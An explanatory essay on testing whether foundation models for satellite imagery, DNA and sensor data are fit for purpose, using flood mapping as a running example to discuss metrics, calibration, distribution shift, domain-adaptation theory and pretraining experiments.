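# Testing whether foundation models are fit for purpose on imagery, genomic sequences and sensor readings

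## What is being tested and what fit for purpose means

A foundation model is a large neural network that a developer trains once on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. The best-known examples work on text. Others work on satellite images, medical scans, DNA or sensor readings, and their appeal is much the same. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (Corley, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) describes that appeal as cheap, easy reuse, in which one model pretrained on satellite imagery should serve for crops, floods, buildings and forests, whatever the sensor or region. A user has to establish separately for each job whether the model does serve.

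An emergency agency that wants flood maps might consider Prithvi-EO-2.0, a model that NASA and IBM pretrained on about 4.2 million satellite image tiles. Developers trained it further to map floods, using Sen1Floods11, a public set of 446 hand-labelled tiles from 11 floods. It scores 0.83 on that benchmark. In *Land cover and flood type govern the detection limits*, Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026) ran it on 19 other floods across six continents and compared its maps with radar-based flood maps from Copernicus, the European satellite programme. Its average score fell to 0.46, and it scored only about 0.04 in towns and under trees. Its accuracy, the share of pixels it classified correctly, stayed near 90%.

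The score here is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels that are water on both maps divided by the number that are water on at least one. It can be far lower than accuracy because it leaves out pixels that are dry on both maps. Suppose a scene has 1,000 pixels, 100 of them under water, and the model finds 90 of these, misses 10 and marks 94 dry pixels as flooded. It has labeled 896 pixels correctly, so its accuracy is 89.6%, but 806 of those pixels are dry land. Its IoU is 90 / (90 + 94 + 10), or 0.46.

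So the agency has four correct figures for one model, ranging from 0.04 to 0.90. The evidence that would justify relying on the maps depends on what the agency wants them for and what it is testing.

### Pretraining and adaptation

Pretraining usually needs no human labels. In masked autoencoding, the method behind Prithvi, the training program cuts an image into patches, hides many of them, and adjusts the network's weights until it can fill in the hidden patches from the visible ones. DNA models are trained in a similar way to predict hidden or upcoming bases. The useful product is the encoder, the part of the network that turns an input into lists of numbers called embeddings. *Accuracy and efficiency of compact foundation models for surface-water mapping during floods* (Farajpoor and Narimani, 2026) tested the smallest version of Prithvi, which divides a crop of 256 by 256 pixels into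 256 patches and gives each patch an embedding of 192 numbers. None of those numbers stands for "flood", and Kolluru and colleagues point out that the ability to map floods comes entirely from the adaptation that follows.

The least compute-intensive way to adapt a model is to freeze the encoder and train a small classifier, called a probe, on its embeddings. Researchers like to compare encoders with probes because a very simple classifier adds little ability, so the score mostly reflects what the embeddings contain. At the other extreme, full fine-tuning changes every weight. It takes more memory and computing time, and it can erase useful features the model learned in pretraining. In *Fine-tune Smarter, Not Harder*, Marti Escofet, Blumenstiel and colleagues (2025) give this risk as one reason to look for lighter methods.

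Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the most common of these lighter methods. It leaves each original weight matrix W as it is and adds a correction made from two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If W is a d × d matrix, B is d × r and A is r × d, with r much smaller than d, training adjusts 2dr numbers instead of the d² adjusted in full fine-tuning. For d = 768 and r = 8, that is 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. *Low-Rank Adaptation of Geospatial Foundation Models for Wildfire Mapping Using Sentinel-2 Data* (Shibli, Nascetti and Ban, 2026) uses adapters with 442,368 trainable weights in total on an encoder of about 86 million.

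The choice among these methods matters much more on some tasks than on others. Marti Escofet and colleagues adapted Clay, another satellite model, to several tasks. On floods, a linear probe scored 89.6 and full fine-tuning 90.4 (these scores average over water and dry land, so they are higher than the water-only scores above). On cashew plantations in Benin, the probe scored 27.5, LoRA 62.3 and full fine-tuning 72.0. Shibli and colleagues found a different ranking for Prithvi. They trained on fires from 2017 to 2020 and tested on later fires in boreal forest and tundra, which were not in the training set. Full fine-tuning scored lowest at 69.4, a frozen encoder with a trained decoder scored 72.0, and LoRA scored 78.8.

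An ordinary test may also fail to show the difference between frozen and fine-tuned versions of a model. Farajpoor and Narimani found that the two versions of the small Prithvi scored almost the same, 0.832 frozen and 0.833 fine-tuned, on new tiles from floods that had also supplied training tiles. The frozen version fell to 0.689 and the fine-tuned one to 0.752 on a flood in Bolivia that had supplied no training tiles. The Bolivian test set has only 15 tiles, so the size of that gap is uncertain. Still, a test result applies to the whole adapted system, which includes the pretrained weights, the adaptation method, the input preparation and the threshold for calling a pixel water. An agency can therefore infer fairly little about the version on its own computers from a good score for "Prithvi".

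### Three distances of transfer

People use the word "transfer" for moves of very different lengths, and evidence about one of them often gets quoted in support of another.

The biggest shift is from text to data such as sensor series or DNA. Developers often reuse only the network design and the method of training by predicting missing pieces, though some also reuse weights trained on text. Text, DNA and sensor data have little in common. DNA has four letters and no spaces between words, and a sensor record has physical units, a sampling rate and noise. The National Academies' *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025), a report on the US Department of Energy's use of such models, warns that models with roots in language and vision "struggle to transfer directly" to the department's scientific computing. Simulations there must obey physical laws, and a single input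 can hold millions to trillions of values.

Moving from ordinary photographs to satellite or medical images is a smaller change, because the data are still grids of pixels. But a photograph has three colour channels, while Sentinel-2, the European satellite mission behind most of the flood and fire maps above, records 13 bands, several of them invisible to the eye. Shibli and colleagues tested DINOv3, a general-purpose image model, on satellite images using one red and two infrared bands. With LoRA it scored 75.8, level with the satellite model TerraMind at 75.6 and below Prithvi at 78.8. They took Prithvi's lead as a sign that pretraining on satellite data helps. That may be right, but Prithvi's encoder was also more than three times the size of either of the others, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from that of pretraining.

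The smallest transfer keeps the same data type but changes the conditions, such as a new region, a new satellite, another hospital's scanner, a different species, or a wristband from another maker. Even this can lower performance. *Prithvi-Complimentary Adaptive Fusion Encoder (CAFE)* (2026) reports that the original Prithvi drops from 82.5 on the usual flood test to 72.4 at a site held out from training. A change of sensor can also give the model a kind of data it never saw in pretraining. Prithvi was pretrained on six optical bands and no radar, so *Assessing the value of Geo-Foundational Models for Flood Inundation Mapping* (2025) fed it radar images through the inputs for blue and green light. The software runs without an error, but testing is needed to find out whether the embeddings are still useful.

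These distances also add up. A model that has crossed from text to heart recordings still has to cope with the next hospital.

### Assurance and intended use

Assurance is the documented evidence and argument that a system is fit for its intended use, kept up to date while the system is in use. The National Academies define it for foundation models as an evidence-based process of showing that a system is reproducible, auditable and fit for purpose, and they tie it to "acceptance criteria declared in advance for a specific task and operating regime". Declaring the criteria in advance matters because a team that chooses them after seeing the results can nearly always find a metric on which the model does well. In the flood case, that metric would be accuracy.

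Verification and validation are terms from older engineering practice. *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, takes both from the quality standard ISO 9000. Verification checks that a system meets the specification its builders worked to, while validation checks that it meets the requirements of a particular intended use. A developer can verify a model alone, but validating it requires knowing who will use it, where, and for what decision, which the developer of a general-purpose model often doesn't know. The National Academies define the terms slightly differently. They count consistency with physical laws, such as conservation of energy, as part of verification, and use validation to mean comparing outputs with the real world. The definitions are not settled, and NIST invited comments on them in a further draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework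 for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), published in August.

An intended use statement records the task, the operating conditions and the decision. For the flood agency, the intended use might be to map open water on farmland along large rivers, within four days of a cloud-free satellite pass, to choose which districts to survey from the air. The acceptance criteria would set numerical thresholds, such as finding 85% of the flooded farmland and having at least half of the marked area be flooded. Prithvi has a fair chance of passing, since Kolluru and colleagues got their best results on river floods and on cropland. If the agency instead wanted to find flooded streets on the first night, Prithvi would be a poor choice because it scores close to zero in built-up areas. Even a perfect model would fail at that task, because the images usually become available two to three days after the satellite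 passes. Fitness for purpose therefore depends on the model, its users, their procedures and their circumstances together.

Most public discussion of AI testing concerns language models, whose testing methods offer little help with imagery, genomic sequences or sensor readings. Evaluators give a language model sets of questions with known answers, ask people or other models to grade its free-form replies, and write adversarial prompts to provoke bad behaviour. Shared software makes much of this routine. Corley and colleagues note that with the most widely used package, an outsider can reproduce a score from the names of the model and the task. But grading works because a competent reader can usually tell a good answer from a bad one. Nobody can tell by eye whether a harm score of 0.73 for a DNA variant is right, or a forecast of when a bearing will fail, or the waterline on a map of a forest.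 Evaluators have to check the output against a measurement of the world, which costs money. Question sets can mislead even when they are about images. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites work by Asadi and colleagues in which fine-tuned models reached top scores on chest X-ray question sets without receiving any X-rays, very likely because patterns in the wording revealed the answers.

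### Calibration

Many of these models give a probability with each answer, and an agency may want to act on it, for example by sending a drone wherever the map is uncertain. That makes sense only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the pixels given a 70% chance of water turn out to be water.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the predictions into B groups, or bins, by their stated probability and computes

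$$\mathrm{ECE} = \frac{n_1\,|\bar{y}_1 - \bar{p}_1| + \dots + n_B\,|\bar{y}_B - \bar{p}_B|}{N}$$

Here N is the number of predictions, n_b the number in bin b, p̄_b their average stated probability, and ȳ_b the share that turned out to be water. (With more than two classes, evaluators usually compare the model's confidence in its top answer with how often that answer is right.) Suppose a map of 1,000 pixels falls into three bins:

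| Pixels in bin | Average stated probability | Share that is water | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.010 |

The ECE is only 0.033 because 800 of the pixels are easy dry land. On the 200 pixels where the model gives water a probability of at least 50%, the average gap is 0.125, nearly four times as large. Farajpoor and Narimani caution, about their own figures, that a low ECE does not guarantee reliable probabilities for the minority class, which is the class that matters in a flood.

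Calibration also transfers poorly to new places. Their fine-tuned model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.004 on floods that had supplied training tiles and 0.025 on the Bolivian flood, where it tended to underestimate the chance of water. The ranking of models also changed from place to place. A U-Net, a conventional image network that they trained from scratch, was better calibrated than the fine-tuned model in Bolivia (0.015) but much worse on average when they held out each of the 11 floods in turn (0.030 against 0.009). An agency using the probabilities needs to check them under its own conditions.

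### Covariate, label and concept shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model meets in use and the data it was trained or tested on. Researchers classify it by what has changed. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper about models that track what students know, gives the standard definitions. Here X is the input and Y is the correct answer. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(X), changes, but a given input still has the same correct answer, so P(Y|X) is unchanged. In label shift, the frequency of the answers, P(Y), changes, but the distribution of inputs for each answer, P(X|Y), stays the same. In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same input now has a different correct answer.

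| | Satellite imagery | DNA | Sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Images come without correction for the atmosphere, unlike those used in pretraining | Sequences come from a species with a different mix of bases, where the same motifs do the same work | A machine runs in colder weather, but a given vibration still means the same fault |
| Label shift | Water covers 4.6% of labelled pixels in one flood and 24.1% in another | Half the variants in the training set cause disease, but only a few of those in a clinic do | Faults fill half of a test-bench record and a thousandth of a factory's |
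| Concept shift | One reference map counts a permanent lake as water, another counts only new flooding | The same sequence switches a gene on in liver cells and does nothing in neurons | After engineers fit a heavier motor, a vibration that used to mean wear is normal |

Real cases usually involve more than one kind of shift. The flood with 24.1% water was in Cambodia and the one with 4.6% was in the United States, so the land surely looked different too. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that a change in where a system operates can bring more than one shift at once. The categories are still worth distinguishing because each kind of shift causes different harm and shows different signs.

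Covariate shift shows up in the inputs, so an agency can check for it before it has any new labels. Farajpoor and Narimani compared their flood images with Prithvi's pretraining data and found that the spread of brightness values within each band was 1.3 to 3.1 times smaller in the flood images. They note that this shows a mismatch but does not measure how much the mismatch reduces accuracy.

Label shift, a change in how common each class is, can make a model unfit for purpose even if it still tells the classes apart equally well. Suppose a DNA model flags 90% of harmful variants and 5% of harmless ones. If half of the test variants are harmful, about 95% of the variants it flags will be harmful. In a clinic where one variant in 100 is harmful, the model would flag 90 harmful variants and 495 harmless ones out of 10,000, so only about 15% of the flagged variants would be harmful.

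Concept shift is the hardest to notice because the inputs may look the same as before. In the flood maps, for example, the Copernicus reference leaves out permanent lakes and rivers, while a NASA product called OPERA DSWx maps all surface water. Against Copernicus, 49% of the area that Prithvi marked was correct on average, and the model found 90% of the flooding. Against the NASA product, which was available for 12 of the 19 floods, 75% was correct and the model found 60% of the water. Part of the difference may come from the sensors and the smaller set of floods, but Kolluru and colleagues attribute it mainly to the definitions. Checking the images would not have revealed that the definitions differed. The agency has to decide which water it wants on the map and then get labels that match.

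## What theory allows one to infer about a new domain

Suppose the flood agency has a model with a good record on past floods, and satellite images of a district where nobody has mapped a flood by hand. It wants to know how often the model will be wrong there. Learning theorists call the labeled past floods the source domain and the new district the target domain. They have worked out fairly precisely what the agency can conclude from source labels and target images, and under which assumptions.

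### A bound on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the standard result. It covers classifiers that choose between two answers, such as water and dry land. For every classifier h in a family H, for example all linear probes on one frozen encoder,

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda$$

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the shares of source and target cases that h gets wrong. The divergence d(S,T) measures how different the source and target inputs are, based on how often classifiers in H disagree with each other on them. It is twice the largest gap, across all pairs of classifiers in H, between a pair's rate of disagreement on source images and its rate on target images. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H achieves.

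The proof compares h with the best joint classifier, h*. Wherever h is wrong on the target, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement there. That rate is at most ½d higher than their rate of disagreement on the source, by the definition of d. On the source they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

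If the source error is 0.05, half the divergence is 0.30 and λ is 0.04, the target error is at most 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.04 = 0.39. The model may do far better than this upper limit, but 0.39 is a weak guarantee for flood mapping. In the Cambodian flood mentioned earlier, water covered 24.1% of the labelled pixels, so a map showing no water would have an error of only 0.24. The bound also applies to the error rate, not to IoU, and in the earlier scene of 1,000 pixels, an error rate of about 10% went with an IoU of 0.46.

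The agency can estimate the divergence without labels. It trains a classifier to tell source images from target images, adds up the classifier's error rates on the two sets, and subtracts the sum from 1 to get half the divergence. If the classifier mistakes 35% of the source images for target images and 35% of the target images for source images, half the divergence is 0.30. A classifier will often separate images from two different satellites perfectly, in which case half the divergence is 1 and the bound is useless.

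A low estimate of the divergence is weak reassurance, however. Ben-David and colleagues point out that a trained classifier gives only a lower limit on the divergence, because a better classifier might have found a difference that this one missed. The theorem needs an upper limit, which is intractable to compute for linear classifiers.

The full theorem also has a term for the limited number of images:

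$$4\sqrt{\frac{2k\log(2m) + \log(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

Here m is the number of unlabelled images from each domain, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and k is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family H is. For a linear probe on the 192-number embeddings of the smallest Prithvi, k is 193. With 10,000 independent patches from each domain and δ = 0.05, the term is about 2.5, which is larger than any possible error rate. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 45 million patches per domain.

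So the theorem does not work as a certificate, and the paper that introduced it did not use it as one. The paper reports a test on product reviews, in which a classifier trained on one type of product judged whether reviews of clothing were positive. It notes that there was far too little data for the bound to give meaningful numbers. But the general pattern held, as error on clothing was higher when the source product was more distant by the paper's measure.

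### Why the last term needs labels

Part of λ is an error rate on the target, so estimating it requires target labels. It can be large even when nothing in the images indicates this, as the two definitions of water from the previous section show. Suppose permanent lakes cover 10% of the pixels in both domains, and the source labels count them as water while the target labels do not. The two sets of images could be identical, with a divergence of zero, but every classifier would still get every lake pixel wrong under one definition or the other, so λ is at least 0.10.

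Ben-David and colleagues assumed that λ was negligible for the product reviews, because words of praise are much the same for books and kitchen equipment. That is a judgement about language, and a flood expert could make a similar one about water. Ben-David and colleagues add that anyone with enough target labels to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. An agency testing a model could use those labels to measure its error directly.

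*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no method can do without λ. In its simplest construction, the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. The odd-numbered points are the source, all with the label 0, and the even-numbered points are the target. The points interleave so finely that the divergence is close to zero for classifiers that cut the line at a threshold. Suppose the target points either all have the label 0 or all have the label 1. The labelled source data and the unlabelled target data are the same in both cases, so any method must treat the cases alike, and its error rates in the two add up to 1. In at least one case, it is therefore wrong half the time or more, however much data it has seen.

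Under covariate shift, the same input has the same correct answer in both domains. Both of these worlds satisfy this condition because no point occurs in both domains, so no labels can conflict. A similar construction covers the case where λ is small and the divergence is large. A guarantee therefore requires both λ and the divergence to be small, even under covariate shift.

These are worst cases, and real floods are not chosen to make a model fail. But an agency that argues its new district is not a worst case is relying on its knowledge of floods, and it should record that knowledge as an assumption.

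Something similar happens in less contrived settings. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) studies foundation models for tables of data and proves that, under its assumptions, their predictions approach a single constant answer for inputs far enough from the training data. Accuracy then depends entirely on how common that answer is in the target. On a forest data set, accuracy fell because the new sites were at elevations dominated by subalpine species, which the constant answer did not match. On an income data set, moving to a group of women did not reduce accuracy, because "low income" was right more often for them. In both cases the model had stopped responding to the inputs, and it took target labels to tell which shift reduced accuracy.

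### Crossing from one data type to another

The Ben-David bound assumes that the source and the target have the same kind of input and the same set of labels. That rules out the longest transfers, such as using a text model on heart recordings. Tran, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Cross-Modal Fine-Tuning*, proved a bound for this case:

target loss ≤ source loss + feature alignment + feature–label distortion + target fitting

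Loss here is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the right answer, so the figures are not error rates. A model that gives 50% to each of two answers has a loss of 0.69. Feature alignment measures the distance between the embeddings of the two data types, scaled by how quickly the source model's loss can change from one embedding to another. Target fitting is the remaining gap between the trained predictor and the best possible one on the same embeddings.

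Feature–label distortion, the new idea, measures how uncertain the target label remains once one knows which source label the pretrained model would assign. For one-dimensional data such as heart recordings, Tran and colleagues started from RoBERTa, a text model, and used a source task of tagging names in news text. A tag such as "person" or "place" means nothing for a heartbeat, but it can still be useful if each tag tends to go with one diagnosis. With two diagnoses, the distortion is 0.69 if each tag covers equal numbers of both, in which case the tags carry no information. If each tag has a 90/10 split, the distortion falls to 0.33. Methods that only bring the source and target embeddings closer together can increase the distortion by placing heartbeats with different diagnoses under the same tag.

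The experiments give the theory limited support. During training, the sum of alignment and distortion correlated with prediction error at 0.996 for heart recordings, 0.989 for a DNA task and 0.965 for muscle signals. But these correlations come from successive steps of the same training process, where one would expect the sum and the error to fall together. They do not show that the sum can rank different models or predict the error at another hospital. The proof also assumes that the pretrained model's probabilities match the true ones in the source domain, and Tran and colleagues do not establish how loose their estimate of the distortion is. Most importantly, the estimate uses labelled target data, so the bound helps a developer who has labels to adapt a model better but does not help an agency without them.

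An earlier experiment shows the same mismatch more concretely. In *Learning Modality Knowledge Alignment for Cross-Modality Transfer*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2024) took a network pretrained on photographs, fine-tuned copies of it on different tasks, and checked how well each copy still separated ordinary photographs by class. Copies fine-tuned on other images did as well as before or better, while those fine-tuned on muscle signals or sound clips lost much of the ability. Ma and colleagues conclude that those tasks relate inputs to labels so differently that the network could reuse little of what it had learned. The evidence is indirect, because pretraining might have helped a network learn the new task even if the network then lost the ability to separate photographs.

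### Reusing old test results

If an agency is willing to assume that only one thing has changed, it can infer much more. Under covariate shift it can reweight its old test results to match the new domain. Each source case gets the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}$$

which is how common such an input is in the target divided by how common it is in the source. The weighted average of the old errors then estimates the error in the new domain. This is importance weighting, and developers use it in training as well as in testing.

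Say the agency has 1,000 labelled tiles, 900 of farmland and 100 of towns, and the model gets 5% of the farmland tiles and 40% of the town tiles wrong. Its error on the old data is 8.5%. The new district is half farmland and half town, so each farmland tile gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each town tile a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. With these weights, the estimated error for the new district is 22.5%.

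The estimate becomes less reliable with fewer town tiles. If only 10 of the 1,000 tiles showed towns, each would have a weight of 50, and those 10 would make up half of the result. The effective sample size, a common measure equal to the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, would be about 40 tiles instead of 1,000. If the source had no towns at all, p_S(x) would be zero for towns and their weight would be undefined. A program that didn't check for this would average over the farmland and report 5%. Weighting cannot recover how a model behaves on a kind of input that has no labels.

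Weighting can also do harm when the source has comparable inputs but the labels have changed. In the impossibility paper, Ben-David and colleagues give two examples with the same labelled source data and the same unlabelled target data, so a developer cannot tell from the data which one applies. Training on reweighted data cuts the target error from 100% to nearly zero in the first example, but raises it from zero to nearly 100% in the second, where the target labels are reversed.

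Label shift, in which only the frequency of each answer changes, allows a different calculation. A model's sensitivity (the share of positive cases it flags) and its false-positive rate (the share of negative cases it flags) both carry over to the new domain. Precision, the share of flagged cases that really are positive, does not. If π is the prevalence, meaning the share of positive cases, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, then

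$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

With s = 0.90 and f = 0.05, the formula gives the figures for the DNA model in the previous section, 95% at 50% prevalence and 15% at 1%. For half of the flagged variants to be harmful at 1% prevalence, the clinic would need a false-positive rate of about 0.9% or lower, and even perfect sensitivity would not make up for a rate of 5%.

Under label shift, the clinic can estimate the prevalence without labels. The model flags a share q = πs + (1 − π)f of all variants, so π = (q − f)/(s − f). If it flags 585 variants out of 10,000, the estimated prevalence is (0.0585 − 0.05)/0.85, or 1%. But the estimate is sensitive to small errors. If the prevalence were 1% but the false-positive rate in the clinic were 5.5% instead of 5%, the model would flag about 635 variants, and the same calculation would give 1.6%.

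### Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

With conformal prediction, the model gives a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one at least a chosen percentage of the time, such as 90%.

To use split conformal prediction, a developer sets aside n labelled cases not used to train the model. Each case gets a score that is higher when the model does worse, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the right answer. The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The cut-off is the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the miss rate the user will accept. For a new case, the output includes every answer whose score would be no higher than the cut-off. With 99 cases and α = 0.10, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score.

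The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the 99 old cases and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The argument makes no assumption about the model, so even a poor model reaches 90%, by answering "water or dry" for most pixels.

The 90% is an average over all cases. If a tenth of the pixels are water, the sets could meet the target while containing the right answer for only 45% of the water pixels and 95% of the others.

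A new district breaks exchangeability, because its pixels do not come from the same pool as the calibration pixels. Even within the old data, pixels are not exchangeable across floods, because those from one flood resemble each other more than they resemble those from another. The agency could treat whole floods as the cases and predict, for example, a range for the total flooded area. It would need at least 9 past floods for 90% coverage and 19 for 95%, because with fewer the required rank is higher than the number of scores. The next flood would also have to be the same sort of event as the past ones. Statisticians can weight the calibration scores to allow for covariate shift, but the weights are the same p_T(x)/p_S(x) as before and fail under the same conditions.

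### Equal scores, different models

The methods so far start from one trained model, but the developer could have ended up with many others, and the usual test may not distinguish between them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data from the source domain but behave differently elsewhere.

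They illustrate the idea with a simple model of an epidemic. Early case counts reveal only the growth rate, β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person is infectious. The values β = 0.3 and D = 10 give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so do β = 0.7 and D = 2. The two versions fit the early data equally well, but under the standard equations about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first and under 5% in the second.

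D'Amour and colleagues trained the same neural network several times, changing only the random starting values. In one experiment, they used a network that detects diabetic eye disease, pretrained on ordinary photographs and fine-tuned on retinal images from the United States and India. Ten versions performed almost equally on the standard test, but their performance varied significantly more on a type of camera that was missing from the training data. Only 287 images came from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical test indicated that the smaller sample did not explain the greater variation (p = 0.007). Two versions that were almost identically calibrated on the four familiar cameras had clearly different calibration on the new one. A similar experiment on skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Accuracy varied more than chance would suggest for one skin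 type (p = 0.03), and D'Amour and colleagues describe that result as exploratory.

D'Amour and colleagues tested simple linear scores that predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. People often inherit neighbouring variants together, so one variant can represent a whole group, and the choice of which one to use is nearly arbitrary. The team built 1,000 scores from the UK Biobank, a large British health database, using different representative variants. All 1,000 did about equally well on British participants, but their results varied far more on non-British participants. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135, so picking the best score on British data was hardly better than picking one at random for use on non-British participants.

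These experiments are six years old, and none of the medical or genomic models was a foundation model in today's sense. The closest was an image network pretrained on about 300 million pictures. Across 30 fine-tuning runs from the same pretrained weights, the standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on the standard test and 1.9 points on images with altered contrast, so large-scale pretraining had not removed the problem. For an agency, this means that a stress test applies only to the exact weights tested. If a supplier retrains the model, even with the same data and code, the result is a new model that needs its own test.

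The results in *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) seem to point the opposite way. The team trained over 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on source data against its accuracy after a shift. On many data sets the points fell almost exactly on a straight line when both axes used a scale that spreads out values near 0% and 100%. In one satellite task, 162 models trained on images from 2002 to 2013 were tested on images from 2016 to 2018, and the line explained 98.4% of the variation in their accuracy in the worst-performing region. Models lost accuracy after the shift, but by a predictable amount, and those that did better on the old images usually did better on the new ones too. Networks pretrained on ordinary photographs lay on the same line.

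The Ben-David bound does not predict this linear relationship, because it only limits how far apart the source and target accuracies can be. Miller and colleagues offer a simplified mathematical model that produces a line, but it requires the shift to be in a random direction, unrelated to anything the classifiers learned. If the line has a slope of 0.7 on the stretched scale and passes through 50% on both axes, a classifier with 95% accuracy on the source gets about 87% on the target, and one with 90% gets about 82%.

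The pattern fails on some important shifts. In tumour detection on tissue slides, models with 95% accuracy at the hospitals they had trained on scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new hospital. Pretraining on photographs did not restore the pattern. On photographs from wildlife cameras, pretrained models followed a different linear trend from models trained from scratch. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) later showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant input features can reverse the relation, so that models with higher source accuracy do worse on the target.

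The two findings are compatible because they cover different ranges of accuracy. Miller and colleagues compared models ranging from crude classifiers to the best networks of the time, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models with almost the same source accuracy. Agencies usually have to choose between closely matched models, and a line can fit the wide range very well without predicting which of three leading models, half a point apart, will do best in a new district.

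If an agency knew the line for a new domain, it could use it to predict a model's target accuracy, as *Data Curation Matters* (2025) describes. But fitting the line requires target labels, which the agency could use to test the model directly. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) avoids the need for these labels by measuring how often pairs of models agree and assuming that accuracy follows the same line as agreement. Its estimates were off by about 2% on average for a newly collected set of ordinary photographs, and by about 5%, 7% and 15% for three sets of artificially corrupted photographs. The figures for the corrupted sets exclude corruptions where agreement itself did not follow a line. Agreement that does not follow a line is a sensible warning sign, but the impossibility theorems still apply, and no check on unlabelled images can guarantee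 that accuracy and agreement share a line.

### How much a labelled test proves

The agency needs target labels, so it has to decide how many to collect. Suppose it tests the model on 300 independent tiles from the new district and finds no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)^300. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the agency can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 1%.

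Tiles are rarely independent, however. If the 300 tiles come from 10 satellite scenes with 30 tiles each, tiles from one scene share the same weather, terrain and sensor angle, and a model that fails on one will probably fail on its neighbours. With m tiles per scene and a correlation ρ between errors in the same scene, the effective number of independent tiles is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

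For ρ = 0.5 this is 300/15.5, or about 19. The same calculation with 19 tiles instead of 300 puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 14%.

More tiles from the same scenes would barely help. With ρ = 0.5, each scene counts for at most two independent tiles however finely the agency cuts it up, so 10 scenes count for at most 20. To get back to a limit of 1%, the agency would need 155 scenes with 30 tiles each, or one tile from each of 300 scenes. The agency cannot estimate ρ from a test without errors, so it has to take the value from earlier tests in which the model made mistakes.

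## Experiments on whether pretraining helps

The flood agency can use a labelled test to learn how often a model is wrong, but not whether it needed a foundation model. A small network trained only on flood images might have scored as well for much less money. To find out, an evaluator has to change the pretraining and hold everything else fixed, which is harder than it sounds. Several well-known results, both for and against pretraining, depended on how much effort the researchers had put into the competing model.

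### From text to other data

Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) claimed in *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* that what a model learns from text transfers to other kinds of data. They took GPT-2, a text model with 124 million weights, and trained only the input and output layers, the position embeddings and some scaling factors, together less than 0.1% of the weights. They tested it on seven tasks, which included recalling strings of bits, working out nested list operations, recognising small images and sorting proteins by how they fold. They reported that it did about as well as networks trained from scratch. On proteins, it scored 12.7%, against 9% for a network trained from scratch.

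Some of these comparisons were uneven. On small colour photographs, the frozen text model had 36 layers, while the network trained from scratch had only 3 because deeper ones were hard to train. A fairer control was a frozen model with GPT-2's design and random weights. Text pretraining beat it by 6.5 points on photographs and 3.4 on proteins. But pretraining only on recalling random bits raised accuracy on handwritten digits from 91.7% to 97.8%, close to the 98.0% reached with text pretraining, so part of the benefit had little to do with language.

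Later that year, Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, repeated four of the tasks and traced the main result to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Lu and colleagues had used a rate of 0.001 for nearly everything. That is close to the point where networks with all their weights free to change stop training properly, so the choice had handicapped the competition. Rothermel and colleagues tried rates from 0.000001 to 0.01 for every version, picked the best on separate validation data and averaged three runs. They also fixed a fault in the software for the list task, which had cut off long problems and dropped the closing brackets, making those problems impossible to solve. Their accuracies, in percent, were:

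| | List operations | Handwritten digits | Small photographs | Photographs read pixel by pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random weights | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| Frozen, text-pretrained | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Fully trained, random start | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| Fully trained, text-pretrained start | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

Text pretraining helped the frozen networks, but they never matched fully trained networks. When all weights were trained, pretraining added 5.8 points on photographs read pixel by pixel, 0.3 on digits and nothing measurable on the other two tasks.

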